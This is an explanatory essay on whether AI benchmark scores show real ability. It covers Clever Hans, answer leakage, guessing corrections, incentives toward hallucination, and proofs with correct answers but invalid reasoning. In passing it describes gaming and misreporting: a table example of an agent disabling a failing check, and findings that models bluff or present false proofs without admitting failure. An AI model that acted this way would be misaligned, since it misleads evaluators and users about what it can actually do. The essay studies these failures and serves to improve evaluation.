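# Right answers for the wrong reasons: answer leakage, test gaming and what AI benchmark scores show about ability

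## What a benchmark score is supposed to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People usually take a high score as evidence of an ability. If a system answers most of a set of mathematics problems correctly, for example, they conclude that it can do mathematics. That conclusion can be wrong, because a system can produce a correct answer without working it out from the problem. It may have guessed, seen the answer in training, or found it on a web page during the test. This problem is older than computers, and a well-known early case involved a horse.

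### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing visitors his horse Hans in his Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot, and he appeared to add, multiply and divide, read and spell, know the calendar and recognise musical tones. Von Osten had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. When Hans began to answer sums he had never practised, von Osten took this as proof that the horse understood what numbers mean.

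Strangers got correct answers from Hans when von Osten was away, which made the obvious suspicion, fraud, less likely. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched the horse over two days and found no sign of a trick. Stumpf then began a longer investigation. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments and described them in detail in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911).

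Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. When he had Hans shown numerals on cards that no person present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. The men repeated each problem after learning the answer themselves, and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

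The horse was evidently getting information from the people around him, so Pfungst next varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when the questioner was certainly out of his sight, and 89% of 56 when the questioner was in view. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had been much harder to interpret, because in 39 of its 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. He was right in 72% of those doubtful tests, and counting them as tests in which he could not see would have made him right in about half of the supposedly blind trials. The calendar tests had a similar flaw. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14, and his keeper, who had been standing by, happened to know those four.

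After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked slightly upward without their noticing, and Hans stopped on this cue about three tenths of a second later. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

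Nobody had cheated. Stumpf thought that years of carrots for correct answers had trained the horse to watch people more and more closely. Von Osten's reasoning went wrong because new questions could not expose this. The cue came with each new question, so Hans could "solve" sums he had never met. He was exposed by changes that separated the cue from the sum.

### Benchmarks, items and graders

An AI benchmark follows the same basic plan as those courtyard sessions. Someone sets a question, the system responds, and a person or a program marks the response. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), a survey of problems with benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a dataset with one or more metrics and a way of combining the results. Each question or task in the dataset is an item. Many items come with a reference answer, or gold label, which is the response the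 benchmark's makers consider correct.

The grader is whatever marks an answer right or wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes three kinds. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A second AI model can mark free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to check them against human judgement. Human experts give the most trustworthy marks, but they are slow and expensive.

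Tests also differ in the kind of answer they require. In a multiple-choice test, the model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) picks one of several listed answers, and a few lines of code can check the choice. In a free-answer test, it writes its own response. If the response is a single number, code can still compare it with the reference answer. If it is an essay or a medical recommendation, many responses may be acceptable, and the grader works from a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that the wish to automate marking can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to measure.

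Tests of AI agents are more complicated. An agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and repeatedly chooses its own next step until it stops. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, gives the agent a real problem report from a public software project. The agent edits the project's code, and the grader then runs the project's automated checks. The attempt succeeds if the checks that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. There is no single reference answer, because many different edits could fix the same fault.

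After an agent test, an evaluator can inspect the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. The two can conflict. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

Results also vary between attempts, so a benchmark must specify how many attempts a system gets and how many must succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time. The chance that it succeeds in all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds in at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

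### Where a model's answers come from

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. A developer builds one by having a program predict the next word across an enormous body of text, called the training data, and adjusting the program's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce its errors. Much of this text comes from internet sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Machine-learning researchers have long guarded against memorised answers by training on one part of their data and testing on the other. Training on internet text weakens this safeguard, because a benchmark published online may end up in the training data.

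A model's training cutoff is the date after which no new material entered its training data. That data cannot include a test item written after the cutoff, but it may include an older problem that closely resembles the item.

After this first stage, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can teach a model to solve hard problems, but it rewards whatever the grader accepts. If some other behaviour earns the same marks as solving the problem, training strengthens that behaviour too, much as von Osten's carrots rewarded his horse for correct answers however it reached them.

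Tool use means that the software around a model lets it call other programs, for example to search the web, do arithmetic or open files, and returns the results to it as text. Tools greatly extend what a system can do, but they also let it find answers that somebody else has already worked out.

### From right answers to ability

The inference from a score to an ability has three steps:

1. The system answered these items correctly.
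2. So it can solve problems of this kind.
3. So it will solve new problems of this kind.

Even step 1 depends on the grader, and graders can both pass wrong answers and fail right ones. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 once "failed" an item about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, some items required the agent to write a script without specifying where to save it, but the grader checked one particular location. Anthropic advises that when a strong model makes many attempts at an item and fails them all, the cause is more often a broken item than an incapable model.

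Step 2 infers an ability that nobody observes directly from behaviour that anyone can check. Researchers often take this step without comment. Kearns points out that they report benchmark results as if these were abilities, whereas the public has no stake in any particular set of mathematics questions and wants to know whether the system can be trusted with a tax return or an insurance price. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts this among the open problems of AI measurement, because claims about abilities such as mathematical reasoning often fail to match what the benchmark measured.

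Step 3 is a prediction, and part of its uncertainty is statistical, because a benchmark contains only some of the problems its makers could have written. NIST has used 22 leading models and three benchmarks to test methods for estimating what it calls "generalized accuracy". Evaluators can use such methods to estimate how far a score might move with a different sample of problems. But the methods take the right and wrong marks as given, so evaluators cannot use them alone to determine whether a model got a right answer by solving the problem.

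In Hans's case, step 1 held but step 2 was false. Step 3 held only while someone who knew the answer stood where he could see them. So a system can keep succeeding at new problems without the ability in question, as long as what it relies on is still there. Philosophers dispute how much this matters to someone who only needs right answers, but a user at least has to know which conditions the success depends on.

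### Construct and validity

Psychologists and examiners have worked for decades on how to infer ability from test scores, and AI researchers have borrowed their terms. A construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure, such as reading comprehension or mathematical reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should define the construct precisely before they choose a benchmark, because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score.

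In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning of test scores, not of the test itself. Scores on the same test can support one conclusion but not another. A high score on a multiple-choice chemistry exam may be decent evidence that a student recognises correct statements about chemistry, but poor evidence that the student could plan an experiment.

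Messick described two ways the conclusion drawn from a test score can be wrong. The test can be too narrow, leaving out important parts of the construct (what it is meant to measure). Or scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. Some of that variance makes a test harder than it should be, as when a history paper requires so much reading that it penalises slow readers who know their history. The opposite, "construct-irrelevant easiness", is the kind relevant to inflated AI scores. It occurs when stray clues in an item give the answer away, or when some of the people taking the test already know the material. His examples are a reading test that uses a passage some pupils know well, and a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece some musicians have already practised.

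Messick described this sort of variance as reliable, meaning that it recurs each time the test is run. Hans's 98% success rate was about as consistent as animal experiments get, but it did not show where his answers came from. Consistent errors also limit Kearns's proposal to combine many benchmarks of the same ability so that their separate faults average out. Averaging works well for faults that push scores in different directions. But if a model's training data held the answers to several public mathematics benchmarks, all of those scores would be too high, and so would their average.

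Messick conceded that deciding what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Skill at explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant if the test is meant to measure a broader mathematical competence. Web search raises the same issue in AI tests. The BrowseComp benchmark tests the ability to find answers that are hard to find online, so search skill is relevant there. But an agent that looks up the published solution to a geometry problem has shown some skill at searching and almost none at geometry.

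The table lists the main ways to get a right answer or a higher score without solving the problem. Clues in the item, recall from training, and finding the answer during the test are forms of answer leakage, in which the system gets the answer, or something that gives it away, without working it out. The developer's choices and gaming the grader are forms of test gaming, which raises a score without raising the ability being tested.

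| Route | In an AI test | In a school exam |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The model picks one of four options with no idea which is right. | A pupil ticks a box at random and is lucky. |
| Clues in the item (a shortcut) | The wording or position of the options gives the answer away. | A pupil has noticed that this teacher's longest option is usually the correct one. |
| Recall from training (contamination) | The training data contained the item and its answer. | The teacher reuses last year's paper, and a pupil has memorised the answers to it. |
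| Finding the answer during the test (search-time leakage) | An agent with web access opens a page that carries the solution. | A pupil looks up the answer on a phone in the toilets. |
| Gaming the grader | An agent told to repair a program disables the check that the program was failing. | A pupil writes a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and the marker gives the benefit of the doubt. |
| Choices made by the developer | A company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. | A school enters only its strongest pupils and advertises the average mark. |

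## How much a correct answer proves, starting with guessing

Guessing is the simplest way to get a right answer without the ability to find it, and the easiest to quantify. A pupil who picks blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time. The same calculation applies to leaked answers, which make a score much less trustworthy than guessing does.

### The likelihood ratio

A result is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it is. In a test of ability, the ratio is the chance of the result if the system has the ability, divided by its chance if the system lacks the ability.

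Suppose a system with the ability answers a four-option question correctly with probability 0.95, allowing for occasional slips, while a system without the ability guesses and is right with probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a correct answer is then 0.95/0.25, or 3.8.

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking the odds are 1 to 100 that the system has the ability. By Bayes' theorem, her new odds should be the old odds times the likelihood ratio of 3.8, so one correct answer brings them to 3.8 to 100. If luck on one item has no bearing on luck on the next, the ratios multiply. Five correct answers in a row then multiply her original odds by 3.8⁵, or about 792, which brings them to about 8 to 1 in favour. A wrong answer moves the odds more than a correct one does. A capable system errs with probability 0.05 and a guesser with probability 0.75, so each wrong answer divides the odds by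 15.

How much a correct answer proves depends on what the system might be doing instead of solving the item. When the questioner knew the number on the card, the horse Hans almost always tapped it correctly. That would be overwhelming evidence that he could read numbers if the only alternative were tapping at random. But it is no evidence of reading if the alternative is that he was watching people's heads, because a horse doing that would be right about as often.

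### When the answers may have leaked

Suppose that each item's answer has leaked with probability 0.8, independently of the other items, and that a system always answers a leaked item correctly. A capable system is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, and an incapable one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The likelihood ratio of a correct answer falls from 3.8 to about 1.16, so the evaluator needs 44 correct answers to get evidence as strong as five provided before.

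A wrong answer, however, still divides the odds by 15, because it can only come from an item that did not leak. A long test can therefore still separate the two systems. Out of 100 items, the capable one should get about 99 right and the incapable one about 85. A perfect score would multiply the odds by about four million.

That calculation assumes that each item leaks independently, which is often unrealistic. Benchmark makers commonly publish all the items in a single file, and if a model's training data includes that file and its answers, it probably includes all of them.

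The following result for a shared leak is this text's own calculation. Let q be the chance that the whole test leaked, whether or not the system has the ability, and suppose that a leak yields every answer. An incapable system can then get all n items right in two ways. Either the test leaked, or it did not and the system guessed correctly n times:

P(all n right, without the ability) = q + (1 − q) × 0.25ⁿ

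However large n is, this never falls below q. The corresponding probability for a capable system cannot exceed 1. So

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/q

and no number of correct answers can multiply the odds by more than 1/q. If q is 0.05, the limit is 20. Three correct answers on a test that certainly has not leaked multiply the odds by 3.8³, or about 55. They are worth more than a perfect score on a test of any length that has a one-in-twenty chance of having leaked. An evaluator who started at 1 to 100 can get no further than 1 to 5.

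Even this limit is too high, because a solver who is right 95% of the time gets a hundred items in a row right less than 1% of the time. A perfect score on a long test therefore starts to suggest a leak, whether or not the system has the ability. With q at 0.05, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 15 after five correct answers and falls to about 1.1 after a hundred.

A real leak may not produce a high score, since a model may recall only some of its training data. If r is the probability that a leak would produce a score at least as high as the one observed, such a score can multiply the odds by at most 1/(qr), which is 40 when q is 0.05 and r is 0.5. Adding test items raises this limit only if it makes such a score harder to reach from memory.

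Luck averages out over a long test because each guess is independent. A guesser can expect to score 25% on a 100-item test, give or take about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 items, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points, and a guesser has essentially no chance of a respectable score. A shared leak exposes all the answers at once, so adding items to the test doesn't make a leak less likely. A second test can help if its answers would have had to leak separately. If two tests each have an independent 0.05 chance of having leaked, their joint limit is 400 (1/0.05²). If both sets of answers were on the same website, the second test adds much less.

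Nobody knows q exactly. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude from a review of detection methods that contamination can rarely be ruled out and that this weakens the inference from score to capability. They are right, but the size of the effect depends on how likely a leak is. If the chance of a shared leak is 1%, a score can still multiply the odds of capability by up to 100, but if the chance is 50%, it can at most double them. An evaluator who has only failed to rule out a leak does not know how large that chance is.

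### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have revealed a flaw if there were one. The men who first examined Hans found no trick, but nothing they did would have made a cue-reading horse fail. Pfungst's large blinders did make Hans fail, and if Hans had kept answering correctly while wearing them, that would have been strong evidence of ability.

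When a system gets a perfect score, the severity of the test is the chance that an incapable system would have done worse. On a clean test of five four-option questions, a system that guesses has a 99.9% chance of doing worse. If there is a probability q that the whole test leaked, the severity cannot exceed 1 − q, so with an 80% chance of a leak it is at most 20%.

Severity and the likelihood ratio both depend on how easily an incapable system could pass, but they can leave different impressions. With q at 0.05, severity can reach 95%, which sounds reassuring, yet the evaluator who began at odds of 1 to 100 still thinks the system probably lacks the ability. Mayo would object to the starting odds, since she does not think scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses in this way. She also criticises likelihood ratios that leave out how a result was selected, for example when someone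 runs a test repeatedly and reports the best score. An evaluator who knows about the discarded attempts can answer that criticism by calculating the ratio for the whole procedure, including those attempts.

The starting odds are often little more than a hunch. Mayo's approach is attractive in practice because evaluators don't need those odds and can instead measure what a system without the ability would score.

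### Correcting scores for guesses

Examiners have long had a rough answer to that question for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a candidate either knows an item or guesses blindly among its k options. For each lucky guess there will be, on average, k − 1 unlucky ones. All of her wrong answers are unlucky guesses, so if she has W of them, she probably also had about W/(k − 1) lucky ones. Subtracting these from her R right answers gives an estimate of how many items she knew:

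corrected score = R − W/(k − 1)

A test-taker who gets 70 four-option questions right and 30 wrong has a corrected score of 70 − 30/3 = 60. She probably knew about 60 answers and guessed the other 40, getting 10 of them right. The estimate is right only on average, because someone who knows exactly 60 answers will typically make between 7 and 13 lucky guesses, for a corrected score of 56 to 64.

If every candidate answers every item, the correction cannot change their ranking, because more right answers always means fewer wrong ones. Automated tests of language models usually work this way. On the public leaderboard that Kearns studied, the software takes whichever option the model rates most probable, so every item gets an answer. The correction still matters for comparing one task with another. The tasks in Kearns's data have between 2 and 19 options, and a raw score of 60% corrects to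 20% with two options but to about 58% with 19.

Item response theory, a branch of test statistics that models each answer separately, deals with guessing in a more flexible way. In its three-parameter logistic model, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly is

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

Here β is the item's difficulty, and α is how sharply the item separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. The guessing parameter, c, is the floor on the probability of success, however low the test-taker's ability. Kearns sets it to 1/k, or 0.25 for a four-option item. A test-taker whose ability matches that item's difficulty will be right 62.5% of the time, which is the 25% floor plus half of the remaining 75%.

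The floor also limits how much a single correct answer can prove. Everyone has at least a probability c of answering correctly, so one correct answer can multiply the odds of ability by at most 1/c, which is 4 for a four-option item. Each further item has its own floor, so the limit grows to 16 after two correct answers and 64 after three. With a shared leak, a single floor, q, applies to all the items together, so the limit stays at 1/q however many are answered correctly.

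Guessing is much less likely to succeed on questions that call for a free answer. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics. Their version of the logistic model has no guessing parameter, though they acknowledge that a model can still guess a final answer, for example when the answer to a hard problem is likely to be a small whole number.

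The correction formula and a guessing parameter of 1/k both assume that a person who doesn't know the answer guesses blindly among all the options, but in practice people eliminate some. Suppose a candidate taking a four-option chemistry test knows 60 answers and can rule out two options on each of the other 40 items. She should get about 80 right and 20 wrong, for a corrected score of about 73. That overestimates how many answers she could have produced without seeing the options, but it may be a fair measure of her knowledge of chemistry, because she needs some of that knowledge to rule out wrong options.

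Elimination also weakens the evidence from each item. If the alternative to full ability is guessing between two remaining options, a correct answer multiplies the odds of full ability by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Ten correct answers multiply them by about 600, compared with more than 600,000 if the alternative is blind guessing. The problem is worse if the system can eliminate options from their wording alone.

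Partial knowledge can also push a score down. Good examiners write wrong options that appeal to people who half understand the subject, and those people may do worse than chance. This is why the guessing parameter is often below 1/k when statisticians estimate it from real answers.

### Penalties and the decision to guess

Exam boards can announce in advance that wrong answers will lose marks. If a wrong answer on a four-option item loses a third of a mark, as in the correction formula, a blind guess gains nothing on average. A candidate who can rule out one option gains a ninth of a mark on average by guessing, so she ought to guess, but a cautious candidate may still leave the item blank. Two candidates who know the same amount can therefore get different marks because one is bolder, and boldness is construct-irrelevant in Messick's sense unless the test is meant to measure it.

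If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so anyone who wants a high score should answer every question.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this last case describes most AI benchmarks. The paper, three of whose authors worked at OpenAI, proves that when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose among models partly by such scores, so the researchers think they end up favouring models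 that bluff. Some human exams penalise errors, including India's JEE entrance exam and the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and the researchers want AI benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in the question.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published with the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. The table shows scores for the same answers with penalties for wrong answers, in points per 100 questions.

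| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1/3 | 25% | −1 | 13 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the two models' ranking. But nobody told either model about a penalty, and the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not establish that accuracy-only scoring caused o4-mini to guess.

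In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to the same four leading models, first without a scoring rule and then with one. When told that only correct answers earned credit, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% right to 46%, while GPT-5 went from 49% to 50%. The gap between them shrank from 12 points to 4, so about two thirds of it probably reflected a difference in guessing rather than knowledge.

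The same researchers tried a simple way to reduce false answers. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. On the plain questions, this reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% in Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who wants a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would therefore have reason not to use this method.

Training can also change how often a model guesses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B by rewarding openly expressed uncertainty as much as a correct answer. Before training, the model rarely abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 27.5% of the questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Most of the questions it skipped were ones it would have got wrong, but it also skipped some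 it would have got right, and its overall accuracy fell.

A penalty helps only if the model can identify which of its answers are unreliable. In the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues also announced effective penalties of 3 and 9 points. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at these penalties, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

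A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. If she crosses out the threes in 13/39, she gets 1/9, but the right answer is 1/3. A marker who sees only her answer to the first question cannot tell her from a pupil who understands fractions. She is not guessing, because she uses the same method every time, and a longer test will not reveal the mistake if her method happens to give the right answer to every question.

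Mathematical benchmarks that mark only the final answer have the same problem. For example, a task might ask for the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. A solver can set a and b to 1, see that C can be at most 2, and correctly answer 2 without showing that the inequality holds for any other values. This trick often works because the critical case in many textbook inequalities is the one where all the variables are equal.

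Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how often models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. They commissioned 200 new problems from International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. One AI judge compared each final answer with the reference answer, and four others checked the steps for generalising from special cases, gaps in logic, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. A solution passed only if it satisfied all five judges. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the final answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%.

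These drops are very large, but part of each may come from the judging. The judge of numerical calculations agreed with human markers on only 71% of the solutions used to check it, while the other three judges of steps agreed on 91% to 96%. The standard is also strict, because one unjustified approximation is enough to fail a solution that may be sound in outline.

Human graders found a smaller gap in stronger models. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed at the Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. About a tenth of the proofs were each marked by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them, which implies that each judge errs about 5% of the time.

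The researchers took 112 problems from an earlier version of MathArena, kept only solutions with the correct final answer, and had the judges decide whether each proof was valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. A correct final answer was therefore a more reliable sign of a valid proof for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for o3, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the final-answer scores.

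Readers also had little warning that a solution was wrong. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3. Even o3 was more likely to present a false proof than to acknowledge that it had failed.

A bad proof does not show that the model got its answer by luck, because it may have found good reasons and written them up carelessly. A valid proof is stronger evidence, because it shows that the answer follows, and hardly anyone produces a long valid proof by guessing. Marking whole solutions therefore almost removes the guessing floor. It does not address a shared leak, because a proof recalled from training is as valid as a new one, and the 1/q limit still applies.

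Proof scores also depend on the grader's accuracy. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the mistakes of an automated proof grader built on o3. The grader scored 10.8% of solutions over a point too high and 12.2% over a point too low. It gave some of the undeserved credit to proofs that closely followed the structure of the marking rubric but relied on a false central claim. It erred most often on solutions that o3 had written.

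One way to avoid this problem is to have models write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Another is to ask for a proof of something false. Any proof a model offers must then be wrong, so the grader doesn't need to follow the mathematics. MathArena now uses both methods alongside final-answer questions, with problems from recent research papers. In results up to October 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.4% of the latest final-answer questions correctly. On the latest Lean problems, from September, it proved 35.8%, while the best model, Opus 5.5, proved 47.2%. The two sets contain different problems, and translating an argument into Lean is a separate skill, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure the share of answers that rest on bad reasoning.

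The change since 2025 is clearest in what the best models do when they fail. The August edition of MathArena asked GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements. It gave 168 responses and never claimed a proof. In 77 of them it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said it could not prove the statement. It also got 13 final-answer questions wrong and labelled all 13 answers as guesses. These labels are useful to a reader as long as the model does not also attach them to most of its correct answers.

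Other strong models more often try to prove false statements. Gemini 4 Argon got between 82% and 88% of the final-answer questions right in the three most recent editions. On the false statements it scored between 40% and 54%, below the 67% that a model would have scored by always declining to give a proof.

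## Does it matter how the answer was reached?

Judges who mark proofs look at how a model reached its answer as well as at the answer itself. The case for doing so rests on an argument that critics of benchmarks often use without stating it in full:

1. A score supports a claim of ability only if the successes behind it came from that ability.
2. An answer that a system did not derive from the relevant input did not come from that ability.
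3. So such an answer does not support the claim.

The relevant input is the part of a test item that a solver must use for the score to show the claimed ability. In a reading test, it is the passage. A pupil who answers the questions correctly without looking at the passage has not shown that she can read it.

Premise 1 is too strict, because evidence can be indirect. Good readers tend to know many words, so a high vocabulary score is some evidence of reading skill, even though knowing words is not the same as reading well. If an evaluator cannot tell whether a pupil copied, a right answer should still raise her estimate of his ability a little, as long as able pupils are right more often than others. A better version of the premise uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answer if the pupil has the ability divided by its probability if he lacks it. Suppose she knows that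 the pupil used the answer sheet. He would have written 56 for 7 × 8 whether or not he could multiply, so the ratio is 1 and his answer should not change her estimate.

Premise 2 is harder to assess because it depends on what an ability is. A pupil who reads products off a printed table is able to multiply if that means giving correct products, but he may not be if it means working them out.

### A machine that looks up its replies

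The best-known argument that it matters how an answer was reached comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was attacking the idea, inspired by Alan Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block pointed out that a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. He imagined a large, clever and well-funded team listing every one of them in which one party's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

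The machine is very simple. When a judge types a sentence, it finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge types again, it keeps only the conversations that begin with the three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them. It will reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

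Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and plays the second's reply against the first. Both games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that Jones is good at chess.

This argument doesn't require a machine to think as people do. Block says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours. He rules out only certain kinds of process, such as searching a vast store of ready-made replies.

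Nobody could build the machine in practice. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might run to 100 sentences, each chosen from about 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies, fairly, that he is refuting a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition need only be conceivable. But an evaluator wants to know how a real system got its answers, and no real system can store a reply to everything. An hour of sensible replies to questions that a judge makes up on the spot is therefore good evidence against pure lookup. A high score on a fixed benchmark doesn't rule out lookup in the same way, because a system can store all the answers; those for SimpleQA would fit on a floppy disk.

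A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Block had considered one possible shortcoming in that behaviour, that replies recorded last year cannot cover this week's news, but he answered that an intelligent being can be ignorant of current events. If the later paper is right, an evaluator could in principle expose any lookup machine by asking the right questions, whereas on Block's view she may sometimes have to examine how the machine produces its answers.

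### Success because of skill

Jones has no skill that could have produced his moves. Someone who has the skill but succeeds for another reason is a less clear case. Ernest Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, describes an archer who shoots well. A gust of wind blows the arrow off course, a second gust blows it back, and it hits the bull's-eye. Sosa calls a shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful. This shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

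The distinction is part of a theory of knowledge in which a person knows something when her belief is true because of her competence. Sosa also applies the idea of performing well or badly to instruments such as thermostats, so an evaluator can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model has a mind. A benchmark normally records only accuracy, so someone who reads the score as a sign of ability assumes that most of the correct answers were apt.

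In a footnote, Sosa adds that the wind-blown shot does show the archer's skill, because the arrow left the bow at a speed and angle that would normally have taken it to the bull's-eye. A spectator who watched the release has evidence of skill that one who watched only the target lacks. Similarly, an examiner who reads a candidate's working may find good evidence of ability even if the final answer owed something to luck.

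### Reliable success

On a rival view, an ability is just reliable success across the right range of cases. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin think that machine-learning researchers mostly work with a view like this. Its usual version is that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds at the task under some conditions. A model can therefore have a capability even if it fails with one prompt, as long as it reliably succeeds with another.

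Harding and Sharadin accept most of this but object that it counts coincidental success as ability. They imagine Kevin, who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries in a long test. He may have seen all these vases before and memorised which are genuine, or he may be separating vases in good condition from worn ones, and the forgeries happen to be worn. In either case he is reliable on the test but can't detect forgeries in general.

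They therefore add a condition. A model has a capability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Roughly, an output is an attempt if one can predict how it would change by assuming that the model is doing the task. The model need not intend anything. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is the correct sum, but it would have done the same for 24 + 34, so this was not an attempt at addition. An evaluator should discard such outputs and see how often the remaining ones are right. If she has to discard most of the outputs, she has little evidence left.

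On this account, how an answer was reached matters mainly because of what it implies about other cases. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, we could fairly say he was able to detect forgeries. Even with a smaller memory, he could safely work for an auctioneer who handled only vases he had memorised. This is compatible with Block's verdict on his machine, although it sounds like the opposite. Block was asking whether the machine could think at all, and the auctioneer doesn't need Kevin to think unless an unfamiliar vase turns up.

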